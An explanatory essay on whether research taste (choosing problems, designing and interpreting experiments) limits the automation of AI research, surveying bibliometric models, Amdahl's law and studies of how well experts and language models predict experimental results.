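# Research taste and problem selection as a barrier to automating research

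## What research taste is and why it might hold up automation

Research taste is the judgment of which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from their results. Researchers usually say that experienced colleagues have it and beginners lack it. It now matters in practice because AI systems do much of the execution, meaning they write code, run experiments and produce analyses once somebody has specified them. This automation has gone furthest in AI research itself. If machines can take over the judgment too, AI research could in principle run without people; otherwise, human judgment may limit how fast the rest of the work goes.

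### One project, decision by decision

The following project is invented, but its setting comes from a sample task in Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research taste in AI systems from P-Zero Research. A researcher has about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages (a token is a word or part of one) and can train a small language model on 500 million of them. The supply is very uneven, with 1.21 billion tokens of German, 38 million of Basque and 12 million of Zulu. The original task sets a goal, the lowest average prediction error across the nine languages, but in this version nobody has given her one.

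She could look for a better way to filter out spam and cookie notices. She could ask how to divide the training budget among the languages, or whether a model trained on a lot of German learns Basque faster. All of these are feasible, and nothing in the data shows which answer anyone will care about in two years. She chooses the budget question because she suspects that repetition hurts the languages with little data. An equal split would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, so the model would train on the entire Zulu collection between four and five times. Choosing this question is an example of problem selection, the part of research taste that decides what to work on.

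Now she needs a first experiment. In the sample exchange that Jaffe and Sherburn print, the opening request is for a plain reference run with equal shares, documents in their original order, no filtering, small collections repeated until they fill their share, every setting at its default, and a report of the error for each language. Once she has written that down, she has no more decisions to make for a while. Somebody still has to write the selection script, start the training run, repair whatever crashes and tabulate the numbers, but that is all execution. By Jaffe and Sherburn's criterion, execution begins when the description of the experiment is complete, meaning that a programmer can implement it without making any research decisions.

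The model does badly on Zulu. The cause may be repetition, junk in the Zulu pages, or a learning rate that happens to suit German. Each explanation calls for a different run, and she has time for perhaps a dozen. Choosing among them takes experimental taste, the part of research taste used to design and interpret experiments for a given problem. Suppose she halves the repetition and the Zulu error falls by one percent. A different random seed might have changed the error just as much, so she uses two more runs to repeat the comparison. She sees the gain again, but it nearly vanishes in a slightly larger model. She can keep investigating, write up a small result, or drop the question and go back to the spam filter. If she writes the paper, she still has to decide what its main claim is.

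Better coding would not have helped with any of these decisions. Choosing a bad problem does more damage than misreading a result, which wastes a few runs, because it makes every later run less valuable, even if the code is clean.

One scientist's anecdotes suggest the same split outside machine learning. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz works with Claude, Anthropic's language model. NDTV Profit reported in *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* (2026) that Claude took around 20 minutes to reproduce results from one of his papers that had taken him weeks to code. In another project, Claude produced a mathematically precise ecology model that experts at first found unremarkable, and a more promising line of inquiry appeared only after a specialist reframed the question.

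### Competing definitions

Researchers define taste more or less broadly. The broadest definition comes from Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who study the inner workings of neural networks. They use the term for the intuition and good judgment a researcher brings to decisions at any stage of a project. This definition covers every choice in the Zulu project, including the paper's main claim, but it doesn't specify what makes one decision better than another. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) adopts it but studies only the selection of experiments.

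Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, do supply a yardstick. For them taste is the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and impact means citations. Write c₁(p) for the number of citations that a paper p collects in its first year, c₂(p) for the second year, and so on. The paper's impact is then the sum of the expected values:

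I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

A model judges well if, given two papers from the same field and period, it usually picks the one with the larger I. It proposes well if the ideas it generates from a given starting paper have a high expected I. These definitions are precise enough to train on, but they leave out the judgments made once a project has begun, including the choice of the next run, the doubt about the one percent and the decision to stop. They also leave out useful work that attracts no citations, such as a training improvement that a company keeps to itself.

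Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste more broadly, as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. Their test leaves out picking problems, because the model is given one. The model can cancel a bad run, but it can't abandon the problem as a poor choice. They measure experimental taste by the computing time it saves, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing time on the same hardware counts as having twice the expert's taste.

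*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines research taste as the judgment of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. The definition leaves out the interpretation of results.

A claim that an AI system has, or lacks, research taste could be about experimental taste or problem selection, and a system may be well ahead in one and behind in the other. The best model in TasteVal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the human expert baseline in experiments on a problem that someone else had chosen. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, a test in political economy, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions.

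### How models learn, and what they can be scored on

Whether judgment becomes easy to obtain, as coding did, depends partly on how language models learn. Training starts with an enormous amount of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts its internal parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. This gives the model broad knowledge, including a good idea of what research papers look like. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned high rewards more frequent.

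The reward used to train a model can come from people. In the standard recipe, as Tong and colleagues describe it, annotators say which of several answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the main model is trained against the predictions. This is expensive, and it captures the preferences of individual annotators. Mathematics and programming allow a better kind of reward, called a verifiable reward, because a program can compare an answer with the known solution, run tests on the code or check a formal proof. Tong and colleagues credit this method with large gains in mathematical reasoning and code generation. But no program can check whether a research question was the right one to ask, and they point out that the method is hard to apply to open-ended work such as generating ideas.

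*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) uses "agent" to mean a system that relies on a language model for its reasoning and adds things like working memory and tools, so that it can run code, read the error message and try again. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Models saturate a benchmark when they score close to the maximum.

AI systems have been quickly saturating benchmarks of research execution. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and requires it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, AI systems went from about 20% on CORE-Bench in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. In a test of Anthropic's own, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview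 about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute figures, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code is, but the comparison between models is fair. In both tests, somebody else had set the goal and the measure of success beforehand.

### The barrier claim

According to the argument that taste is a barrier, execution will become easy while judgment stays hard, or becomes easy only much later. Research needs both, and no number of well-executed experiments makes up for a pointless question, so judgment would limit the pace of research.

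Anthropic accepts a version of this, writing that people have the advantage "for now" in picking the problems that matter, knowing how far to trust a result and recognizing a dead end. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI similarly says that people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the important bottlenecks.

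Anthropic refers here to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that puts numbers on the idea. Suppose a share f of the work gets faster by a factor s while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose execution takes 90% of a project's time and deciding takes the other 10%. If machines execute ten times faster, the whole project goes about 5.3 times faster. If they execute a hundred times faster, it goes about 9.2 times faster. Even instant execution would make the project only ten times faster, because deciding would still take a tenth of the original time.

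Computing power also limits AI research, perhaps more than time does. Experiments cost money to run even when nobody has to write the code. A lab with a fixed stock of chips can do only so many runs, and what it learns depends on which runs it picks. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore treat experimental taste as a multiplier on computing power. The argument applies more strongly to problem selection, where a mistake can use up the whole budget.

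Some evidence that judgment is the scarce part of research comes from Owen's 2024 interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. They said that high-level planning takes relatively little dedicated time but is crucial to a project's productivity, and they expected it to be harder to automate than coding. All eight predicted that automation over the following five years would concentrate on implementation rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. The group was small and spoke before today's agents existed, and the TasteVal result suggests that they were too pessimistic about automating at least some of the analysis.

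OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents using a scheme from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty research tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. This is weak evidence that research taste is a barrier to automation, because planning takes people little time too. The decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, so a token count would not reflect its importance, whether a person or an agent made it.

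Anthropic staff working with Claude now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so the pressing question is already which ones to choose. Human code review has also become a bottleneck. It is unclear how much of the backlog better judgment would clear, and how much reflects a lack of computing power or staff.

Even if AI couldn't take over any of the judgment in research, automating the rest would leave room for a great deal of acceleration. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, Amdahl's law caps the speedup at twentyfold. The real limit is probably lower, because this calculation assumes that each project needs the same amount of judgment as before. When experiments are easier to run, people tend to run more of them, and somebody has to make sense of the extra results.

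The claim could also be wrong for any of three reasons. First, taste may be learnable. Tong and colleagues try to teach it from citation records, and Anthropic notes that models once couldn't explain why a joke is funny and later could. Second, search may replace taste. A lab that can execute ideas with little effort could try many and keep the ones that work, if it has enough computing power and can tell which ones worked. Third, progress may need little taste. Anthropic leans towards this view of its own field, where most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But that process still involves judgment. Epoch AI's example of a task that takes taste is deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe.

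## How much better choices of problem are worth

Choosing problems well helps only if problems differ a good deal in value and somebody can tell the good ones beforehand. Publication records show that research results differ enormously in value. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can identify good problems beforehand, because a scientist with a string of successes may have chosen better problems, done better work on ordinary ones, had more help or been lucky.

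### Unequal output and unequal impact

Lotka's law, which Alfred Lotka proposed, describes how many papers the authors in a field write. The share of authors with n papers is

f(n) = C / nᵃ

where C is a constant for the field. Lotka put a at 2, though it varies between disciplines. With a = 2, for every 100 authors with one paper there are 25 with two, 11 with three, 6 with four and 4 with five. If we carry the count on to ten papers and round to whole people, we get 155 authors and 294 papers. Thirteen of those authors, about 8%, have at least five papers each, and together they wrote 87 papers, about 30% of the total.

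Citations are also unevenly distributed. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), counted the citations physics papers received within ten years of publication. The counts roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve and the counts have a long tail of large values. On the fitted curve, the median paper has about seven citations, one paper in a hundred has more than about 75, and the top tenth of papers receive around 40% of all citations.

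Fashions in citation could produce some of this inequality, but other measures of success are also skewed. According to *A Social Network Analysis of Treatment Discoveries in Cancer*, most clinical trials in cancer end on the borderline between success and failure, and a few succeed spectacularly. One industrial group of about 75 researchers had roughly 10,000 casual ideas in a decade. These led to about 1,000 invention memos, 100 patent applications, 10 commercially significant patents and one that changed an industry. Anyone able to spot that idea at the start could have saved the group most of its work, but the figures don't show whether this was possible.

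### Shockley's eight hurdles

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, looked for the source of the inequality in the steps of research itself. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some people publish at least fifty times as fast as others, a far wider spread than in how fast people run a mile. He suggested that a paper has to clear a series of hurdles. The ecologist Brian McGill lists them in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*. The researcher must think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper and persist through revisions. If h₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, h₂ the second and so on, the rate of publication is proportional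 to

h₁ × h₂ × … × h₈

Somebody who is 50% better than average at each of the eight steps is therefore 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as productive as the average person. Multiplying the steps also explains why productivity is roughly lognormally distributed, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve.

Three of the eight hurdles belong to research taste: finding the problem, recognizing the result and knowing when to stop. Being 50% better at those three multiplies output by about 3.4, and being 50% better at the other five multiplies it by about 7.6. McGill concludes that all eight hurdles matter about equally, which makes coping with rejection a quarter of the job. But they come out equal partly because output is measured in papers. A paper on a dull problem adds as much to the total as one that opens up a field, so by this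 measure choosing a good problem can't matter more than posting the manuscript.

In this model, automating execution can raise the success rate only so far, because each h is a probability and can't go above 1. Suppose a researcher has an even chance at each of the eight hurdles, so that one attempt in 256 becomes a paper. If machines made success certain at the five hurdles outside taste, one attempt in eight would succeed, a 32-fold gain. Any further gain, up to eightfold, would have to come from better taste.

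### A personal factor times a random draw

Sinatra and colleagues examined whether some people's papers are also consistently more important, using the records of 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. Their main results come from 2,887 of them, each with a career of at least 20 years, at least ten papers and at least one paper every five years.

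Sinatra and colleagues first looked at when a scientist's most-cited paper appears. In the sequence of a scientist's papers, it is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. It usually comes in the first 20 years of a career, but only because scientists publish most then. When they shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers, they got the same pattern. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

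A scientist's best paper could then be pure luck. Sinatra and colleagues tested a model in which every paper by every scientist is a draw from the same distribution, so that scientists differ only in how many papers they write. It failed, because very highly cited papers tend to come from people whose other papers also do well. They therefore added a personal factor:

c = Q × p

Here c is the number of citations a paper has after ten years, p is its random potential, drawn from a distribution that is the same for everyone, and Q is a number that belongs to the scientist and stays fixed. To estimate Q, they average the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtract the average of log p for the whole population and undo the logarithm:

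Q = exp(⟨log c⟩ − ⟨log p⟩)

Because of the logarithms, a single hit has little influence on Q. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

The fitted variances are 0.93 for log p and 0.21 for log Q, so about four-fifths of the variation between papers comes from the random draw, p, and the rest from the personal factor, Q. For a given p, a scientist one standard deviation above the median in Q gets about 1.6 times the median scientist's citations, and a scientist at the threshold of the top 1% gets about 2.9 times as many. For a given Q, a paper with a p at the threshold of the top 1% gets more than nine times the citations of a paper with the median p, but that luck helps only one paper, while a high Q helps every paper the scientist writes.

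This matters for automation because easier execution mostly means more papers. According to the model, a scientist with a Q of about 1.2 must write at least 100 papers before the best one can be expected to reach 30 citations. For a scientist with a Q of 10 and the same output, the best paper can be expected to reach 250. Doubling the number of papers adds about seven citations to the low-Q scientist's best paper and more than fifty to the high-Q scientist's. If the same holds for research done with AI, people with a high Q will gain the most.

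Sinatra and colleagues found similar patterns in six other disciplines, and *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that the model also fits careers outside science. But *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that a fixed Q can't describe changes within one person's career, and proposes a model with spells of unusually strong work. Such a spell could come from finding a rich problem and writing several papers on it, but also from a good collaborator.

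### Is Q taste?

Sinatra and colleagues describe a scientist who picks a project at random, with potential p, and then improves it by a factor Q. The data can't show whether Q reflects only skill in working on problems or also skill in choosing them, because nobody observes p separately. Suppose one physicist always picks problems with twice the usual potential and does an average job on them, while another picks at random but gets twice as much out of every problem. The formula gives both the same Q, since it assigns any steady advantage to the person. For the same reason, the fitted correlation of zero between Q and p doesn't show that everyone chooses equally well.

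The stability of Q is some evidence against the idea that it is mostly taste, since taste should grow with experience. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers each, and in 95% of cases the change in Q was no larger than chance would produce. People may acquire most of their taste before or during their earliest papers, which a comparison of halves would miss, or better judgment may make up for some other decline. Taste may also be only a small part of Q.

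Technical skill, clear writing and a rich department would also raise Q. Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know how Q depends on education, institution or gender, and that the mathematics stays the same if Q reflects something other than ability. They did check the influence of collaborators, and the results changed only slightly when they divided the credit for each paper unequally among its authors or left out individual collaborators. One brilliant collaborator is therefore unlikely to explain a typical high Q, but a whole career among strong colleagues still could.

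Another rival explanation is cumulative advantage, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. Early recognition brings money, students and readers, and these bring more recognition, so small initial differences can grow large even among equally able people. Readers of McGill's commentary proposed this instead of Shockley's hurdles, and McGill accepted that it may be correct. A steady Q is evidence against an advantage that keeps growing, because a growing reputation should draw more citations to later papers. But an advantage fixed early, for instance by a first job at a famous laboratory, would look just like a personal trait. The sample also leaves out everyone who quit early, and early impact slightly raised the odds of staying.

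Some scientists might have consistently more success than others even if they are no more able. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites studies of misprints in reference lists. The misprints spread from paper to paper, which suggests that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. With that much copying, some papers become famous by chance. The basic version of this copying model doesn't fit the careers that Sinatra and colleagues studied, but the paper argues that an upgraded version could. This is also a reason to doubt citations as a training signal for AI.

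### Which problems scientists choose

A more direct approach is to classify the problems themselves. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013 preprint, published in 2015) builds a network of chemicals from about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, linking two chemicals if they appear in the same article. An article can repeat a known link, make a new link between known chemicals, or jump to a chemical nobody has studied before. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links were repeats, 12.4% were new and 1.8% were jumps. The mix hardly changed, although the number of possible new links grew from 22 times the number of known links to 188 times.

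Papers that took more risk were cited more. Over 1983–2002, papers with only repeated links averaged 8.38 citations, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a jump 12.90. These averages cover only published work, so Foster and colleagues calculated how often a risky project would have to succeed to be worth trying. A project's expected citations are its chance of publication times the average for published papers of its type. A new link therefore breaks even with a repeat if its chance of success is 8.38/11.00, or 76%, of the repeat's chance. For a jump the figure is 65%. For example, if 80% of repeat projects succeed, about 61% of new-link projects and 52% of jumps would have to succeed to break even. Foster and colleagues think risky projects probably succeed less often than that, which would make repetition the better choice for someone who only wants citations.

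Yet scientists do take such risks, and Foster and colleagues think they hope for exceptional recognition. In the 30 years before their awards, winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry used more jumps than scientists in general, and more new links within existing clusters of related chemicals. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the winners took more risks, judged better which ones to take, or were just lucky. Their categories are also too coarse to measure taste directly, since trying an unstudied chemical shows an appetite for risk, and taste is mostly knowing which chemical to try.

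Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, modeled research as a series of experiments that gradually uncover a network of facts. They found that biomedical scientists stay close to molecules already known to be important. They conclude that this probably helps careers but slows discovery, especially in mature fields, where more risk and less repetition would speed it up. Evans, a coauthor of both studies, told UChicago Medicine, for *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), that funders could reward whole groups, or fund people instead of projects, so that researchers can spread their risks. If conservative choices come from incentives, many scientists may already know of better problems than the ones they work on, in which case their publications would understate their research taste.

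Simulations also suggest that better choices would speed up discovery. In *Experiment Selection in Meta-Analytic Piecemeal Causal Discovery*, simple rules for picking the next experiment saved a lot of work compared with picking at random, though this is a weak baseline because working scientists don't pick at random. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, populations dominated by "mavericks", simulated scientists with a looser research strategy, found the true model fastest. A population split equally among the types of scientist also did well, so part of the benefit may come from variety in the community rather than any one member's good judgment.

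### Separating the choice from the work

The career data show that some scientists' papers consistently receive more citations than others', and the chemical data show that published work on riskier problems receives more citations on average. Neither dataset separates choosing a problem from working on it, because the same people usually did both. If all of Q were taste, a one standard deviation increase in taste would multiply citations per paper by about 1.6. The true figure is probably lower because skill, resources and reputation must account for some of Q, though occasional good choices would count as luck rather than as part of Q. Models of AI progress mostly rely on survey estimates of how much taste varies among researchers.

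An experiment could better measure the value of choosing good problems by having several people choose problems and giving them all to the same team, without revealing who chose which. Paying people to work on every problem would be expensive, but AI agents that can execute research make the test more affordable. Somebody would still have to judge what the results were worth, perhaps years later.

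## Predicting results before the experiment is run

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to run it. In the Zulu project, an experienced colleague might have guessed that the one percent gain would vanish in a larger model, and saved several runs. Predicting results is therefore part of research taste, and it is easier to test than most other parts because running the experiment shows whether the prediction was right.

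Even a mediocre predictor can save a lot of work. Suppose 10% of ideas succeed, and a predictor approves 80% of the good ideas and rejects 80% of the bad ones. Out of 100 ideas, it approves 8 of the 10 good ones and 18 of the 90 bad ones. So 8 of the 26 approved experiments succeed, or about 31%, three times the rate without the predictor. In general, if a share b of ideas is good, and the predictor approves a share t of the good ones and a share w of the bad ones, the success rate among approved experiments is

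b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·w)

The predictor also rejects a fifth of the good ideas. A lab with far more ideas than it has the computing power to test loses little from this, unless the predictor tends to reject unusual ideas and the most valuable ones are unusual. The predictor helps less when success is rare. If only 1% of ideas succeed, the same predictor raises the success rate to just under 4%, so about 25 of every 26 approved experiments still fail.

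### How well people predict

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast the result of each treatment in an experiment on motivation. Participants worked at a task under 15 treatments, some with monetary incentives and some without. The average forecast came close to the real results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts, because individual errors partly cancel in an average.

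In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, an expert's citations, academic rank, field and experience with similar settings had no correlation with the accuracy of their forecasts. As a group, the experts forecast more accurately than undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample, but they ranked the treatments no better, and someone choosing which experiment to run mostly needs the ranking. DellaVigna and Pope could also use signs such as effort and confidence to pick out non-experts who forecast better than the experts. The forecasters did not expect these results, so researchers may not know which of their colleagues to ask. But this is one experiment, on a subject everyone knows something about, and experts may have a larger advantage in a field such as particle physics.

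Researchers have also bet on whether published findings will hold up when somebody repeats the study. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays a dollar if the replication succeeds, so a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance. Dreber and colleagues ran such markets on psychology studies in 2015, and the prices correctly predicted 71% of 41 replications, against 58% for a survey of the traders. Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. Thirteen (62%) replicated, very close to the average rate the market had predicted. Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects in 2021 and found that the markets had correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of 103 findings.

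The market forecasts look less accurate when judged by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) gives the market forecasts from Gordon and colleagues a score of 0.220 and finds them too optimistic. A statistical measure called predictive power scored about the same, at 0.216. The traders also had an easier job than someone planning a new experiment, because they could read the original result.

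### Language models against experts

Language models are trained on far more papers than any person has read, which could help them predict results. But the training text may also include the results they are asked to predict. A fair test therefore needs results that weren't in that text, usually ones that appeared after the model's cutoff date, when the text ends.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts in the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each of its 200 items pairs an original abstract with a version whose result has been changed, and the test-taker has to pick the original. A model's answer is the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model. The models averaged 81.4%, while the 171 human experts, mostly doctoral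 students, postdocs and faculty, averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from the people with the most expertise on each item raised the human average to 66.2%.

Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had seen the BrainBench items in training. Memorized text has a much lower perplexity than its complexity would suggest, and the items showed no sign of this. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have had a preprint in the training text.

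BrainBench is easier than real forecasting because the test-taker reads a finished abstract, whose authors knew the results when they wrote the background section. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they use the rest of the abstract, including its hints. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, call the task easy, since even a small model can exceed 80% after extra training. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on backward text also do very well, which suggests that a high score doesn't require anything like a scientist's reasoning.

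*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, covering 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 read the experimental material and simulated the answers of a representative sample. The researchers used the difference between its answers in two conditions as the forecast. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, which matched or exceeded that of human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for studies still unpublished at the model's cutoff date, but GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects.

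Models do worse in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tests them on 405 questions that experts wrote from physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 2025. A model reads the setup and what the team measured, then predicts the outcome, with web search switched off to stop it looking up the paper. The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, while human experts scored about 20% on questions in their own subfields. The newest of these models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

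But the experts knew which results they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked them to rate how feasible each result was to predict without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. An expert can skip the experiments with foreseeable results and spend the money on the others, but a lab that relied on the models' ratings wouldn't know which experiments to skip. On BrainBench, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the perplexities instead of asking for a rating, so a model may contain information about its reliability that it can't report.

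Giving models tools and time doesn't solve the problem. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents up to eight hours, web access and a GPU to rank laboratory experiments by their outcomes. One task is to rank the yields of 13 copper-catalyzed reactions that differ only in one additive. A hundred tasks come from recent papers. To limit leakage, Tu and colleagues removed identifying details, forbade agents to look up the results and screened what their tools returned. Another 16 tasks use unpublished results, which no model can have seen.

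A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. The best of 13 configurations (each a model with particular software and settings) averaged 0.478 on the public tasks. Twelve of the 13 beat random rankings on the unpublished tasks. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum instead of medium reasoning effort took nearly five times as long and didn't improve its score. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because Tu and colleagues chose the public tasks partly by how difficult they were for GPT-6 Astra.

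The agents' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Similarly, on BrainBench, items that were difficult for one model tended to be difficult for others (average correlation 0.75), but the correlation between models and people was only 0.15. Averaging works for human forecasters because their errors differ, so averaging several models would probably help less, and mixing people with models might help more.

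### Predicting machine-learning results

Wen and colleagues tested whether models can predict which of two AI research ideas will work better. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, along with the benchmarks used to compare them, and removed the results from the descriptions. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, then tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after June 1, 2024, the model's cutoff date. The system, which could retrieve only papers from before that date, picked the better idea 77% of the time.

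Without this training, the model was right only about half the time. Wen and colleagues compare that to random guessing, but they showed the model each pair of ideas in both orders and counted conflicting answers as wrong, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. The untrained model may have had some ability to judge the ideas but also a bias toward one position in the pair.

Twenty-five researchers predicted the results for 45 pairs on topics they knew, with five people judging each pair and spending about nine minutes on each answer. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the most accurate person on each topic gives 27 correct pairs, though choosing those people after seeing the results inflates their score. The sample is too small to show how large the system's advantage is.

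The system was also right about 21 of 33 pairs from unpublished projects, where leakage is impossible, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts, such as preferring newer or longer ideas. Across 289 possible shortcuts that a language model suggested, the system's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% where it gave the wrong one. The system therefore seems to use such cues, or something correlated with them, without depending on them.

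Training on past results can matter more than model size. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that a small model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1% on idea pairs from public leaderboards after fine-tuning, against 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. Mule and colleagues split their main data by idea, not by date, so the small model may have learned from its general training how well many of the methods do. This makes the result weaker evidence about forecasting new work, though they also report that the skill carried over to a separate set of results from 2024 onwards.

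In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict how much an idea will change a score, which a choice between two ideas doesn't show. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working solutions for eight old machine-learning competitions, and 269 gave usable data. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the existing code and its score, the idea and the planned code change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, so its predictions and the actual score changes shared about half their variation. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.38 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 only 0.13.

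Bansal and colleagues also work out what R² means for choosing. Suppose predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. An idea with a prediction of z then has an expected outcome of ρz. If the best of N ideas is expected to lie m standard deviations above the average, then so is the highest of N predictions, and the idea with that prediction has an expected outcome of ρm. Choosing by prediction therefore captures a fraction

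ρm / m = ρ = √R²

of the gain from the best idea. For Opus 5.5 this is 70%, and for Kimi K3 it is 36%.

These figures probably overstate how well the models predict results. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, and telling a harmful change from a helpful one is easier than ranking changes that are all meant to help. Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of ideas, including those meant to do harm. The competitions are also old and public, so the models may have read which methods did well in them. There were no human predictions to compare with the models'. The value of research has a heavier tail than a bell curve, so missing a single idea can lose more value than the formula implies.

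Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimate large changes. When an idea moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But any sensible forecaster who can't tell which ideas will have large effects will predict cautiously, and so underestimate the large ones. A better check for bias is to take predictions of a given size and average the actual changes. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8 (the R² of 0.49 divided by the fitted line's slope of 0.61), so by this measure its predictions were slightly too bold.

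Records of earlier experiments improve a model's predictions much more than extra reasoning does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, totalling about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. They asked models to predict the gain from each proposed change and compared the predicted ranking with the real one. Across five settings, the average rank correlation rose from 0.506 without records to 0.774 with results from earlier experiments in the same setting. Records from other settings also helped, raising the correlation from 0.628 to 0.729 in five pretraining settings. In a comparison of 13 models in one setting, the weakest model with records predicted better than the strongest without them.

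The language model did more than look up similar experiments. One change was a variant of the Muon optimizer. Most similar changes had helped in other settings, so a simple statistical method that copies the nearest examples predicted a gain of 0.018. But this setting already used Muon, and the change made the score worse by 0.036. The language model, working without records, predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035.

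Wang and colleagues hid the test experiments' results from the models and, in the tests across settings, also removed near-duplicates from the records. They did not include human forecasters, so it isn't clear whether an engineer who had read the same records would do better. Their results suggest that part of what people call taste is remembering how earlier experiments turned out. If so, a company with a large private archive of experiments, including failures, may predict results better than outsiders with the same model.

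*MLE-World* (2026) trains a language model to predict what a machine-learning program will print, including its validation score and any crash, without running the program.

### TasteVal's prediction test

Jaffe and Sherburn included a prediction test in TasteVal, using experiments that people and models had designed while working on its tasks. They kept only experiments that had run successfully and whose descriptions made sense on their own. They then drew 1,173 of these from 120 runs on four tasks, with at most ten from each run. They give the model the task, the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the run, and the description of the next experiment, and it predicts that experiment's validation score. The tasks are unpublished, so the answers are not online.

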